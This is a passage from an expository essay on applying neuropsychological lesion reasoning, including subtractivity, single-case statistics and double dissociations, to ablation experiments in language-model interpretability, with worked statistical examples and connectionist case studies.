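- Another region takes the function over and gets worse at its own job.
- The remaining regions start to process information in a way that no healthy brain does.

Only the last of these violates subtractivity, and Fischer-Baum and Campana know of no evidence that it happens. Brain scans often show extra activity on the right side when people read after a stroke on the left, but this could be a takeover or greater use of a pathway that existed before the stroke. The activity may not help, since in one study disrupting areas on the right improved patients' ability to name pictures. But patients who recover and then have a second stroke on the right tend to lose much of what they regained.

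However, takeovers are a serious problem for claims about where a function is located. Suppose a stroke destroys a region on the left that normally handles reading, and its counterpart on the right, which normally recognises faces, takes over some of the reading. The patient's face recognition gets slightly worse as a result. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the left region recognises faces. Interpretability researchers often make claims of this type, for example that a certain attention head retrieves a name, so they should worry about takeovers more than Caramazza did.

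Caramazza defended the assumptions mainly on the grounds that they work. Fischer-Baum and Campana agree, since other methods have often supported conclusions that came from patients. For example, *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory?* combined brain imaging with the selective memory deficit of a patient called JB, and found that subtraction works at least for short-term memory for speech sounds. But Kosslyn and Intriligator think very few insights have come from patients alone. *Neural Bases of Language Recovery After Stroke Can Only Be Fully Understood Through Longitudinal Studies of Individuals* (2025) reports that averaged studies of recovery reach conflicting conclusions, while scans of individuals over time show several distinct patterns of reorganisation. This is a new argument for studying single cases, but it also means transparency may hold for one patient and not for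 another.

### Is the patient a model or a prompt?

To apply these assumptions to a language model, researchers have to decide what counts as the patient. They could treat the model as the patient and each prompt as a test question, so the Dallas prompt would be one question put to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Universality would then mean that other models are organised in the same way, and a researcher who made claims only about Claude 3.5 Haiku would not need to assume this. They would still need a good sample of questions, because one answer is not enough to describe a patient's memory.

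Alternatively, researchers could treat each run of the model on a prompt as a separate case. Universality would then mean that the model uses the same mechanism on every prompt of a given kind. This fits worked examples better, since a researcher explains one run in detail and hopes that others are similar. An average over many prompts would correspond to a group study.

The choice of what counts as a patient affects how to read a study's statistics. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) tested six sizes of the language model Pythia on 2,000 prompts built from 30 sentence templates. They point out that their confidence intervals describe variation over prompts, not over independently trained models. If a model is a patient, they gave thousands of test items to one patient of each size. They also checked the trend in a second family of models, which helps,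 but the intervals cannot show how much two separately trained Pythia models of the same size would differ.

### Shared weights and separate parts

If each run is a case, a finding from one run may not hold for others, even though every run uses the same weights. The weights determine what the model does on all possible inputs, and different inputs use different parts of the model. An attention head recalculates where to attend for each prompt, and only a tiny fraction of a model's features are active at any one token. A person can likewise recall the answer to 7 × 8 and work out 17 × 8 step by step with the same brain. A worked example is a claim about which part of the model produced one answer, and only measurements on other prompts can show how often that part is responsible.

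Caramazza's warning about averages therefore also applies to prompts. Suppose the answer depends entirely on head A for half of the prompts and entirely on head B for the other half. Each head then has half the maximum effect on average, so a circuit built from these averages would contain both heads, even though no run relied on both. This mistake is easier to avoid with models than with patients, because the researcher knows exactly what they changed in each run and can look at the individual effects before averaging them.

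Modularity is also uncertain. A language model's components are separate in that researchers can alter one head without altering another, but this doesn't mean that each head has its own function or that each function depends on only a few heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) tested this for induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence by looking up what came next the previous time. Ablating the five strongest induction heads removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of this ability, depending on the model, and the smallest effects were in the two largest GPT-2 models tested.

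In Pythia-2.8B, ablating a much larger group of heads removed 97.1% of the ability, while ablating the same number of heads outside the group removed only 2.9%. So damage can be selective, but the group contained 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, a much larger share of the system than the small components in a neuropsychologist's diagram represent.

Glymour's assumption that a task needs all of its pathways also looks doubtful for language models. In the Dallas example, either of the two pathways might have been enough by itself. Glymour notes that alternative pathways make it harder to identify a system's structure from the effects of damage.

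### When later layers compensate

A model's weights stay fixed while it processes a prompt, so ablating a head can't cause the model to learn a new method, as a patient might over months of recovery. In this respect, subtractivity holds by construction. But the rest of the model often makes up for part of the loss, as later heads seemed to do in the Aunt Sally example. Researchers call this self-repair. It became widely known through *The Hydra Effect* in 2023, which described later layers of a language model compensating for the ablation of an earlier one.

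Gupta and colleagues measured how much of the damage such responses undo. They used prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should continue with "Mary". Some heads, which they call retrieval heads, find the right name and raise its logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. Others, called copy-suppression heads, partly counteract this by lowering the logit of whatever name the model is about to produce. The researchers measured the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one.

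When they ablate retrieval heads, the direct contribution of those heads disappears. Gupta and colleagues call this loss the deficit, and show that the actual drop in the output is:

harm = deficit − release − backup − normalisation

Release is how much less the copy-suppression heads subtract than before, because there is less for them to suppress. Backup is the net change in what all the other heads and MLP blocks contribute. The last term comes from a rescaling step at the end of the model and is usually small. If damage were simply subtractive, all three terms would be zero and the harm would equal the deficit.

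In GPT-2 XL, ablating the ten strongest retrieval heads triggered 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.51 came from backup and 0.32 from release. In the Pythia models, the amount of repair depended heavily on size. For a deficit of 0.5 logits, the smallest model (410 million parameters) compensated by about 0.55, so it favoured the right name slightly more than before the damage. The largest model (12 billion parameters) compensated by only about 0.12, leaving a deficit of about 0.38.

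A researcher who studied only the smallest model, and looked only at its output, might have concluded that these heads do nothing for the task. Glymour's formal analysis leaves out inhibitory connections, as theories in the field usually did, but Glymour notes that with such connections an injury could produce abilities that healthy people lack. Copy-suppression heads are connections of this kind, and they had the largest standing effect in the smallest model. The comparison also shows that transparency can vary between models, since the same amount of damage to the same type of head had very different consequences across the six models, even though all were trained on the same data in the same order.

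Patients' lesions usually weaken a function rather than remove it, and repair also occurs after partial damage. Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten retrieval heads in the 410-million-parameter model at low precision, using deliberately poor settings. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54.

### Is self-repair really a repair?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the model does not detect the damage and react to it, although the word suggests that it does. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried about half of the verdict. They then varied the signal in these neurons gradually instead of deleting it, and called its strength the dose, λ. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal activity. At λ = −1 it has the activity it would have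 if a true statement were false, or the reverse. At λ = 0 its activity is halfway between the two and favours neither answer.

For a later part of the model, *r*, the contribution to the verdict roughly followed a straight line:

contribution of *r* = own + γ × λ

Here "own" is what *r* contributes regardless of the signal, and γ is a fixed number that describes how strongly *r* depends on the signal. If γ is negative, *r* opposes the signal in the intact model. Weakening the signal weakens this opposition, which looks like compensation. Of the 81 later parts that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at intermediate doses fairly well.

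If they are right, these later parts do in the damaged model what they do in the intact one. This resembles RV's case, where the location system existed before the damage. In Fischer-Baum and Campana's terms, no new function appears and subtractivity holds. But the account contradicts the simpler idea that a component's importance equals the drop in performance after its removal. The account covers only one task. Ahmad and colleagues also chose parts of the model whose effects on words like "true" and "false" were easy to read, so the share with negative slopes may not be typical. They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on prompts like the one about Mary and John, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line and all seven opposed the signal.

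The dose also shows that one procedure can cause different damage on different prompts. For a pair of statements, one true and one false, let *m* be the average of the neuron's two activities, and let Δ be its activity on the other statement minus its activity on the current one. Setting the neuron to a value *v* gives the dose:

λ = 2(*m* − *v*) / Δ

Suppose the neuron's activity is 3 on the current statement and −1 on the other. Then *m* is 1 and Δ is −4, so setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −0.5. If the activities are 3 and 1, the dose is −2. If they are 2.2 and 1.8, it is −10. The researcher set the neuron to zero each time, but the first intervention left it between its values on the two statements, and the last pushed it far past its value on the other statement. Caramazza objected to averaging over patients because their lesions differ in unknown ways. Averaging the effects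 of an ablation over prompts has a similar problem, except that the researcher can calculate how the doses differ.

### Better lesions, stranger states

In most respects interpretability researchers have much better lesions to work with. Their lesions are exact and reversible, and they can repeat the same one on any number of prompts. Neuropsychologists rarely have detailed tests from before a patient's stroke, and they have to wait for informative patterns of damage to turn up, whereas an interpretability researcher can produce any pattern on purpose.

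Interpretability researchers can also switch off the compensation. Gupta and colleagues ablated retrieval heads while holding the copy-suppression heads and the main backup heads at their values from the undamaged run. In the smallest Pythia model, a deficit of about 0.8 logits did no harm when the rest of the model could adjust, but the harm was 0.73 when these heads were held fixed. In the largest model, holding them fixed raised the harm from 0.58 to 1.02. This directly tests something neuropsychologists have to assume, because nobody can hold the rest of a patient's brain at its state from before the stroke.

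The disadvantage is that an ablation can put a model into a state that no ordinary prompt would produce. A brain lesion may also send abnormal signals to healthy regions, but a patient has usually lived with the damage for some time before the tests. An ablated model has had no chance to adapt, and its later layers were not trained on the signals they now receive, so their response may be weak evidence about normal processing. Ahmad and colleagues found that their straight line held only for doses between −1 and 1, that the response levelled off beyond that range, and that ablation to zero often falls outside it. Replacing a component's activity with a value from a closely matched prompt is safer because the component stays within its normal range, though the combination of that value with the rest of the run may still be one that never occurs normally.

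## How a dissociation is measured in a single case

Removing enough of a language model makes it worse at almost everything. So when a model stops completing acronyms after researchers ablate some of its attention heads, this is weak evidence that those heads had a special role in acronyms. The evidence is stronger if the same ablation leaves other abilities intact. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a dissociation, and they have developed statistical tests for deciding when one patient's results show it.

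### Kinds of dissociation

A single dissociation is damage that impairs one task while sparing another, or impairs it much more. There are two types:

- In a classical dissociation, the patient is impaired on one task and performs normally on the other.
- In a strong dissociation, the patient is impaired on both tasks but much worse on one of them.

"Normally" needs a cutoff, such as scoring within two standard deviations of the average healthy person.

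A double dissociation combines two cases with opposite patterns. H.M., who could not form new long-term memories, had normal short-term memory. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) pairs him with K.F., who had a severe head injury. When K.F. heard two digits, he could repeat only the first, but he learned pairs of words as well as healthy people do.

The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber, who introduced the term in 1955, also required the two patients to have damage to different brain regions, because he wanted to know where functions are located. Cognitive neuropsychologists later dropped this requirement because their theories are about components of the mind rather than regions of the brain.

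### When two tasks share one resource

A single dissociation can occur even if both tasks depend on the same component. Suppose task A needs 80% of a component's capacity and task B needs 40%. Damage that leaves 60% of the capacity will impair A and spare B. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice called this a resource artefact. Chater and Ganis (1991), in *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, compare it to walking and running. Many people can walk normally but hardly run, and this isn't because running uses different parts of the body.

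Karl Lashley's experiments on rats in the 1920s seem to show the same thing in a brain. As Davies recounts, destroying more than 15% of the cortex seriously disturbed a rat's ability to run a complex maze, wherever the damage was. Lesions of up to 50% did not affect its ability to run a simpler maze. A rat that had lost 30% of its cortex would therefore show a dissociation between the two mazes, probably because one is harder.

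Double dissociations are useful because a resource artefact can't easily produce them. In the example where task A needs 80% of the capacity and task B needs 40%, damage that leaves between 40% and 80% impairs only A, and damage that leaves less than 40% impairs both, so no amount of damage impairs only B.

However, this depends on how researchers define the opposite pattern. Shallice showed that a single resource can make one patient better at task A and another better at task B. Suppose performance on A holds up well under mild damage and then collapses, while performance on B declines steadily:

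| | Capacity left | Score on task A | Score on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 70% | 95% | 70% |
| Patient 2 | 30% | 10% | 30% |

Suppose patient 1 does better on task A than on task B, and patient 2 does the reverse, but patient 1 outperforms patient 2 on both. Both tasks could still depend on a single resource, with patient 2 having less of it left. Ruling this out requires a crossover, in which patient 1 does significantly better than patient 2 on task A and significantly worse on task B. If losing some of the resource never improves performance, the patient with more of it left will do at least as well on both tasks, so a single resource cannot produce a crossover. Davies points out that even two classical dissociations might not amount to a crossover, because the differences between the patients may not both be significant. A crossover excludes only the single-resource explanation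 and does not settle whether the tasks have separate mechanisms.

Published cases sometimes show dissociations mostly in one direction. Rath, Domahs and colleagues (2015), in *Patterns of linguistic and numerical performance in aphasia*, reviewed patients tested on both numbers and language. On tasks that don't require understanding, such as reading aloud or reciting a sequence, they found eleven results in which patients handled numbers better than letters and none in which they handled letters better. Researchers have usually explained such advantages by proposing that numbers automatically activate their meanings. But letters may simply be harder, since there are 26 of them and only ten digits, and that would produce the same one-way pattern. When numbers were compared with whole words, 22 results favoured numbers and nine favoured words. Those nine results are hard to explain if words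 are simply harder than numbers.

### Comparing one case with a few controls

Neuropsychologists decide whether a patient is impaired by comparing the patient's score with those of healthy people, called controls. *Single case-control design for the study of the neuropsychological deficits and dissociations* (Ferreira-Correia, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) applies this comparison to a rare inherited disease in South Africa. The researchers matched controls to each patient on age, education, type of school and ethnicity, because they used the controls' scores to estimate how the patient would have scored before the illness. Such close matching tends to leave few controls.

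A simple way to make the comparison is to subtract the controls' mean *m* from the patient's score *x* and divide by the controls' standard deviation *s*. The result is a z-score, and a table of the normal distribution gives the share of healthy people who would score at least as far from the mean. But this overstates how rare the patient's score is, because it treats *m* and *s* as the true values for all healthy people when they are estimates from a small sample.

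In 1998, John Crawford and David Howell proposed a test that allows for this:

t = (*x* − *m*) / (*s* √((*n* + 1) / *n*))

Here *n* is the number of controls, and researchers look up the result in the t distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom. The square root is there because *x* varies between individuals, with variance *s*², and *m* varies between samples of *n* controls, with variance *s*²/*n*. The t distribution has thicker tails than the normal distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in *s*.

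This differs from an ordinary one-sample t-test, in which the researcher divides by *s*/√*n*. The CBU statistics Wiki's *Comparing a single (patient) score to controls* explains that the ordinary test treats the patient's score as a constant, whereas Crawford and Howell assume it varies as much as a control's score does.

The same test works for ablations. Suppose that ablating a candidate circuit lowers a model's accuracy on some task by 12 percentage points. The researchers also ablate 20 random sets of components, each the same size as the circuit, which lowers accuracy by 4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3. The table compares the possible calculations and shows how the results would change if the researchers had run only five random ablations with the same mean and standard deviation.

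| Method | Random ablations | Statistic | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|
| z-score | 20 | 2.67 | 0.004 |
| Crawford–Howell | 20 | 2.60 | 0.009 |
| Crawford–Howell | 5 | 2.43 | 0.036 |
| One-sample t-test | 20 | 11.9 | below 0.0001 |

With 20 controls, the z-score makes the circuit look about twice as unusual as it should, and with five controls, more than nine times as unusual. The one-sample test is badly misleading here because it tests whether random ablations lower performance by 12 points on average, which nobody had proposed.

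The controls have a different role in this example than in a hospital. Running the intact model is enough to establish that accuracy fell by 12 points. The random ablations show whether damage to this circuit is worse than damage of the same size elsewhere. A worked example has only one prompt and therefore no accuracy, so the researcher could instead use the drop in the log-probability of the answer. The result would then apply only to that prompt.

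Tests that compare a single case with controls miss many real effects, and McIntosh (2017) described them in a talk as inherently low-powered. In the example, with 20 controls, ablating a circuit has to lower performance by about 9.3 points, or 1.77 standard deviations more than the average random ablation, to be significant at the 5% level (one-tailed). An unlimited number of controls would reduce this threshold only to 1.64 standard deviations, because a single case is still one draw from a variable population.

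### What random ablations can hide

Crawford and Howell's test assumes that the controls' scores are roughly normally distributed. Ferreira-Correia and colleagues note that this assumption often fails on easy tasks, where nearly every healthy person gets full marks, and that when it does, small samples increase the risk of wrongly finding a deficit. The test can be run with five controls, but they required at least 20 and dropped measures on which all the controls scored the same.

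Ablations probably have this problem more often than patients do. Removing most heads changes very little, while removing a few of them is disastrous. Researchers can avoid assuming a normal distribution by ranking the candidate among the controls:

p = (1 + the number of controls with at least as large an effect) / (*n* + 1)

Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, used this approach to test induction heads, which copy repeated sequences. In each of eight small models, Saldaña Ulloa ablated the head with the strongest induction behaviour and compared the damage to copying with the damage from ablating 24 random heads. The effect was significant in three models, each with p = 0.04, the lowest value possible with 24 controls (1/25). These models had the same p-value even though the head's z-score was 9.57 in one and 2.07 in another. Reaching p = 0.01 takes at least 99 random ablations,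 which is usually feasible in a model but would be very difficult with closely matched patients.

The same experiment shows why the size of a drop means little by itself. Ablating the top induction head changed the copying score by 1.41 in Pythia-70M but by only 0.47 in OPT-125M, a small model from Meta. Yet the z-score was only 0.89 in Pythia-70M, compared with 9.57 in OPT-125M. Pythia-70M has only 48 heads, so losing almost any of them can presumably be disruptive.

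### The difference between two tasks

A patient who is significantly impaired on task A but not on task B doesn't necessarily show a dissociation, because the patient may have only just failed one test and only just passed the other. In the ablation example, the cutoff for impairment was 9.3 points. If random ablations affect two tasks equally, the same cutoff applies to both. Ablating a circuit that lowers the score by 9.5 points on one task and 9.1 on the other would then count as impairing only the first, though the two drops differ by just 0.4 points.

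This error is common. If a patient's true deficit on both tasks is exactly at the cutoff, each test will be significant about half the time. If chance errors on the two tasks are independent, the tests will disagree in about half of such patients. *Evaluation of criteria for classical dissociations in single case* (2005) reports simulations of patients with equal deficits on two tasks. Conventional criteria produced false dissociations at a very high rate, while criteria that Crawford and the statistician Paul Garthwaite had developed kept the rate acceptable.

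Crawford and Garthwaite, in *Detecting dissociations in single-case studies*, ran similar simulations for strong dissociations and found that two methods rarely misclassified a healthy person. But the more relevant mistake is finding a dissociation in someone who is equally impaired on both tasks. Similarly, a method that never finds a dissociation in an undamaged model could still find one after an ablation that impairs the model on every task.

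Researchers therefore need to test the difference itself. For each control, they subtract the score on task B from the score on task A, and then check whether the patient's difference is unusual:

t = ((*x*ₐ − *m*ₐ) − (*x*ᵦ − *m*ᵦ)) / (*s*_diff √((*n* + 1) / *n*))

The subscripts refer to the two tasks, and *s*_diff is the standard deviation of the controls' differences. It depends on the correlation *r* between the tasks:

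*s*_diff² = *s*ₐ² + *s*ᵦ² − 2*r* *s*ₐ*s*ᵦ

Suppose ablating the circuit that lowered the score on task A by 12 points lowers the score on task B by 7, and random ablations again lower both scores by 4 on average, with a standard deviation of 3. The damage to A is significant (p = 0.009) and the damage to B is not (p = 0.17). If the correlation between the tasks across random ablations is 0.5, the difference in damage gives t = 1.63 and a two-tailed p of about 0.12, which is not good evidence of a dissociation. If the correlation is 0.8, a random ablation nearly always affects both tasks to a similar degree, so a gap of 5 points is more surprising, with t = 2.57 and p of about 0.02.

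*Simple dissociations for a higher-powered neuropsychology* proposes that a significant difference between tasks should be enough to establish a dissociation, without requiring a clear deficit on either one. In simulations, this criterion detected more true dissociations. It also seems sensible for ablations, since comparison with the intact model already shows whether performance on each task fell.

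The formula above uses raw scores, which is a problem when the tasks have different scales. Suppose ablating a circuit lowers the score by 5 points more than the average random ablation on both tasks, but random ablations have a standard deviation of 1 point on task A and 5 points on task B. The raw effects are equal, but in standard deviations the circuit's effect is 5 above average on A and 1 above average on B, which looks like a large dissociation. *Dissociations in neuropsychological single-case studies* (2022) warns that choosing wrongly between raw and standardised scores can create false dissociations and hide real ones, and that neither choice is always right. Crawford and Garthwaite also have a test for standardised scores, which is more complicated because each task's standard deviation is an estimate.

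### Matching the lesions and the tasks

These tests are only as reliable as their controls. For an ablation, the random sets should contain the same number and type of components as the set being tested, preferably from the same layers. The induction-head experiment on Pythia-2.8B matched at least the number and type.

Equal size doesn't guarantee equal severity, though. Some heads are nearly inactive on a given prompt, and the dose that a zero ablation delivers varies from prompt to prompt. Researchers can measure severity by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's probabilities for the next token before and after the ablation. For probability distributions *P* and *Q*:

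KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(token) × log(*P*(token) / *Q*(token))

The KL divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The researchers could choose random ablations whose KL divergence is close to that from ablating the circuit. They should probably measure it on unrelated text, because an ablation that destroys the model's answer on the task prompts necessarily changes the probabilities there. Matching the KL divergence on those prompts would therefore remove some of the effect they are looking for.

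The tasks should also be equally difficult, and equal accuracy isn't enough to show that they are. Suppose the intact model gets every item right on both tasks, but the right answer leads the next best by 5 logits on task A and by 0.5 on task B. An ablation that reduces the lead by one logit on both tasks will leave accuracy on A at 100% and reduce accuracy on B to zero. Comparing the leads instead of the accuracies shows that the ablation affected both tasks equally. Researchers can also ablate random sets of components of increasing size and plot how fast performance on each task declines, which is roughly what Lashley did with rats.

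Tasks can differ in more than difficulty. Rath and colleagues criticise a published case in which a patient had lost arithmetic facts but could still retrieve words. The examiners had tested word retrieval by asking the patient to name pictures, which is quite unlike recalling the answer to a multiplication problem. Rath and colleagues instead gave 60 people with aphasia number and language tasks designed to require the same kinds of processing.

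Saldaña Ulloa's experiments include a dissociation that doesn't meet this standard. Ablating the top induction head in Pythia-160M impaired copying far more than most random ablations did, but it barely affected the model's ability to tell real words from illegal strings of letters. The strings required 4.32 more bits per byte than the words before the ablation and 4.36 more after it. Saldaña Ulloa concludes that the two abilities have dissociable mechanisms, which may well be true. But the two scores are on different scales, and perhaps no single head matters much for recognising words. Excluding that explanation would require another head whose removal impaired word recognition but barely affected copying.

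### A lesion study that withdrew its results

Saldaña Ulloa's main lesion experiment shows that matching severity can still leave serious problems. Some people with brain damage can write but not read, and others show the reverse. The experiment tested whether damage to a language model could separate two roughly similar abilities, comprehension and production. Comprehension meant giving the correct written form a higher probability than one competitor, and production meant writing that form when the model always chooses the most probable token.

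The tasks were too unequal to compare by counting successes. To produce a one-token answer, the model has to rank it above every other token in the vocabulary, including the one competitor it has to beat in the comprehension task. Every success at production is therefore also a success at comprehension, so counting successes could never show a model that can write but not read.

Saldaña Ulloa therefore switched to graded scores and ablated one attention head, attention layer or MLP block at a time. Let *a* be the average log-probability of the correct form, *b* that of the competitor, and *c* that of the most probable token. The scores were:

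comprehension = *a* − *b*

production = *a* − *c*

The first statistic was meant to find parts of the model whose removal damaged one score more than the other. But the damage was so uneven that in GPT-2 the largest damage to production was more than 100 times the median. Saldaña Ulloa tried three ways of putting the two kinds of damage on the same scale, and none worked. One left the variance of one kind forty times that of the other, so if the two were uncorrelated, about 98% of the variance in their difference would come from the more variable kind. All three versions of the statistic mostly measured how badly an ablation had broken the model, with correlations between −0.88 and −0.97, and they flagged the largest lesions as selective.

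Replacing each damage score with its rank solved the scale problem, but it also capped the difference between ranks at 1. With several hundred parts to test, shuffled data produced differences as large as 0.96, so no real effect could stand out.

The second statistic combined all the ablations to test whether the two kinds of damage were correlated. Saldaña Ulloa used KL divergence here to compare lesions of equal severity. The correlation was positive in all three models tested, between 0.22 and 0.48, but this is weak evidence that comprehension and production are linked, because both scores contain *a*, and any ablation that lowers the probability of the correct form lowers both. Changes in *a* alone explained 96% of the variance in damage to production and 57% of the variance in damage to comprehension. When Saldaña Ulloa removed the shared term algebraically, the correlation fell to 0.13.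 Removing it by regression left a correlation indistinguishable from chance.

Saldaña Ulloa withdrew both statistics and argues that no pair of scores based on a model's output can separate reading from writing. The argument is convincing for scores calculated from the same next-token probabilities, but less so for tasks with different prompts and answers, such as completing an acronym and naming a state capital, because their scores share no term. A few very large lesions could still distort a comparison between those tasks, so researchers should check whether their measure of selectivity correlates with total damage.

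## Whether a double dissociation shows separate mechanisms

Suppose a pair of lesions passes all of these tests and produces a full crossover, which rules out a single shared resource. Neuropsychologists have often taken such a pair as evidence that the two tasks depend on separate mechanisms. Researchers can check this inference in artificial neural networks, because they know a network's structure before they damage it.

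### The classical inference

If tasks A and B each need a component that the other doesn't, then damage to the component only A needs impairs only A, and damage to the one only B needs impairs only B. When both patterns appear among patients, separate components are a natural explanation.

For example, Davies recounts that in the dominant 1960s theory of memory, information reached long-term memory through short-term memory. The theory could explain H.M., who might have lost something that only long-term memory requires, but not K.F., who learned new material normally despite having very poor short-term memory. Tim Shallice's first response to K.F.'s case was that it was theoretically impossible. Because of this evidence, researchers moved towards theories with a second route into long-term memory.

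The conclusion is fairly modest even here, since two tasks can each have a component of their own and still share all the others.

### A network that reads two kinds of word

Deep dyslexia is a reading disorder in which people with brain damage make errors of meaning, such as reading "river" as "ocean" (Plaut and Shallice, 1993, *Deep Dyslexia*). People with the disorder usually read concrete words better than abstract ones. Patient P.W. read 67% of concrete words correctly but only 13% of abstract words. Another patient, C.A.V., had the opposite pattern, reading 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract words correctly. *Commentary on Thomas* points out that researchers have used this contrast to argue for separate modules for the two kinds of word.

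Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, examined a network that showed both deficits but had no separate part for either kind of word. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes the network as having 32 units for letters, which connect through 10 hidden units to 98 units for features of meaning. These connect through another 10 hidden units to 61 units for speech sounds. The meaning units also exchange signals with 10 "clean-up" units.

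After training on 40 words, the network's connections from the letters produce a rough version of a word's meaning, which the clean-up units then refine into the exact meaning. In this network, concrete words have more features of meaning than abstract words, and their features tend to occur together. Concrete words therefore depend more on the clean-up units, and abstract words depend more on the connections from the letters.

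Removing 20% of the connections between the letters and the hidden units severely impaired the reading of abstract words and mostly spared concrete ones. Removing 70% of the connections to the clean-up units impaired the reading of concrete words more than abstract ones. Both parts help to read both kinds of word, but someone who saw only these two damaged networks might have concluded that one part reads abstract words and the other reads concrete words.

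Plaut also compared lesions that removed the same number of randomly chosen connections. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, report that damage to either pathway could produce either deficit, although damage to each pathway usually produced a particular one. This is a more serious problem for single cases, because a researcher could know a lesion's exact location and size and still draw the wrong conclusion about what that pathway normally does if the lesion happened to be unusual.

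Malharin and colleagues looked for the same effect in a simpler network, in which 51 letter units connect directly to 113 meaning units, which also connect to each other. They trained ten versions, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. Damage to the connections from the letter units usually affected abstract words more, but at every level of damage some of the 100 copies did worse on concrete words. Damage to the connections among meaning units affected concrete words more in nearly every copy. So they reproduced Plaut's result for one pathway but not the other.

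But they counted even the smallest difference between the average errors on the two kinds of word as a dissociation. Many of the reversals would probably fail a test like Crawford and Garthwaite's.

### The tails of a bell curve

Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, describe apparent double dissociations in a network with only one route and one mechanism. They argue that these are simply the tails of a bell curve. Suppose a researcher makes thousands of copies of a network, removes different random connections from each, and subtracts each copy's score on task B from its score on task A. Most differences will be close to the average, but a few will be far above or below it. One copy from each extreme may then form a double dissociation, even though both started with the same structure and lost the same number of connections.

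Davies describes a later experiment by Plunkett and Bandelow that shows how rare such pairs can be. They trained a network to produce regular and irregular plurals and past tenses. They then made 13,720 lesions, each removing a random 1% of the connections. They called a task intact if the damaged network kept at least 95% of its original performance, and impaired if it kept 50% or less. In 126 of the damaged networks, regular past tenses were intact and irregular ones were impaired, while the reverse was true in only one.

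A double dissociation had therefore appeared without separate mechanisms, but half of it depended on a single lesion out of 13,720.

### Do larger networks behave differently?

In 1995 Bullinaria and Nick Chater argued that double dissociations of this kind are a side effect of using small networks. They trained networks on regular items, which all follow the same rule, and irregular items, which don't. Regular items usually survive damage better, because training on one of them strengthens connections that also help the others. In small networks, some lesions harmed the regular items more, which produced convincing double dissociations. These disappeared in larger networks, where only the expected single dissociation remained.

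Bullinaria explains this by measuring how much each hidden unit contributes to an output:

*C* = (contribution of one hidden unit) / (sum of the contributions of all hidden units)

Suppose three hidden units contribute +9, −8 and +2, for a total of 3. Losing the first unit changes the total to −6, and losing the second changes it to 11. Each unit is then almost a module, and removing it can cause errors on the items that rely on it. With many more units, each contribution is usually small compared with the total, so a lesion has to remove many units before the output changes. In one of Bullinaria's examples, many contributions were larger than the total in a network with 30 hidden units, but very few were in one with 100. Preventing single units from having such large effects can take tens or hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task requires.

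Bullinaria argues that this doesn't contradict Plaut's result. Plaut lesioned two parts of the network that have different roles, and abstract and concrete words depend on those roles to different degrees. Bullinaria thinks the only remaining disagreement is about whether to call the two parts modules. On this view, the double dissociation correctly indicated that the network has two parts with different roles, but it was misleading about what the roles were. The parts specialise in rough approximation and clean-up, rather than in abstract and concrete words.

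That reply doesn't explain the reversals, in which damage to one pathway caused the deficit that usually came from damage to the other. But Plaut's hidden and clean-up layers had only 10 units each, so some of the reversals may be the kind of accident that Bullinaria and Chater found in small networks. Plunkett and Bandelow's count of 126 to 1 also fits Bullinaria and Chater's claim that damage rarely destroys regular items while sparing irregular ones.

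Bullinaria later found an exception. Items that appear often during training also survive damage better, so Bullinaria trained a network with 100 hidden units on the irregular items about 30 times as often as the regular ones. This roughly balanced the advantages of regularity and frequency. Light damage then destroyed mostly regular items, and heavy damage destroyed mostly irregular ones. This reversal happened at different rates depending on whether Bullinaria removed hidden units or connections, so the right amount of each kind of damage produced a full crossover.

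Common English verbs are more likely to be irregular, because rare irregular verbs tend to become regular or fall out of use. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, note that researchers have often assumed that different ways of damaging a network are equivalent.

Modern language models are far larger than any of these networks, but size alone doesn't rule out the problem, which depends on how large the removed component's contribution is relative to the total. For example, removing one of the few neurons behind a true-or-false verdict in Ahmad and colleagues' study could have effects like those in Bullinaria's small networks. Researchers can measure these contributions before they interpret a lesion.

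### How much should a double dissociation count?

Davies thinks that critics have attacked a claim that neuropsychologists never really relied on. A double dissociation doesn't prove that two mechanisms are separate, but no other evidence in psychology proves a theory either. It supports whichever explanation predicts it better. If T₁ is the theory that both tasks use one mechanism, T₂ is the theory that they use separate ones, and DD is the double dissociation, then Bayes' theorem gives:

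P(T₂ | DD) / P(T₁ | DD) = [P(DD | T₂) / P(DD | T₁)] × [P(T₂) / P(T₁)]

The first ratio on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how far the evidence should shift the balance between the theories. Plunkett and Bandelow's experiment gives an estimate of its denominator. The probability that two of their damaged networks, picked at random, form the double dissociation is 2 × (126/13,720) × (1/13,720), or about 1.3 in a million. To estimate the numerator, researchers would have to do the same kind of damage to a network with separate routes for regular and irregular verbs. If double dissociations are more common in that network, finding one favours separate routes, though other evidence could still favour a single route overall.

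The figure of 1.3 in a million applies to two cases chosen at random. A researcher who looks through thousands of cases for a striking pair is much more likely to find one, whichever theory is true.

Davies also uses an example with invented probabilities to show why the location of the damage matters. Suppose a double dissociation has a probability of 0.001 if there is one mechanism. If there are two, there is an even chance that they occupy different places in the brain. When they do, lesions in different places produce a double dissociation with probability 0.1, and lesions in the same place never do. When they don't, the probability is 0.001, as before. If nobody knows where the lesions are, and the same place and different places are equally likely, then:

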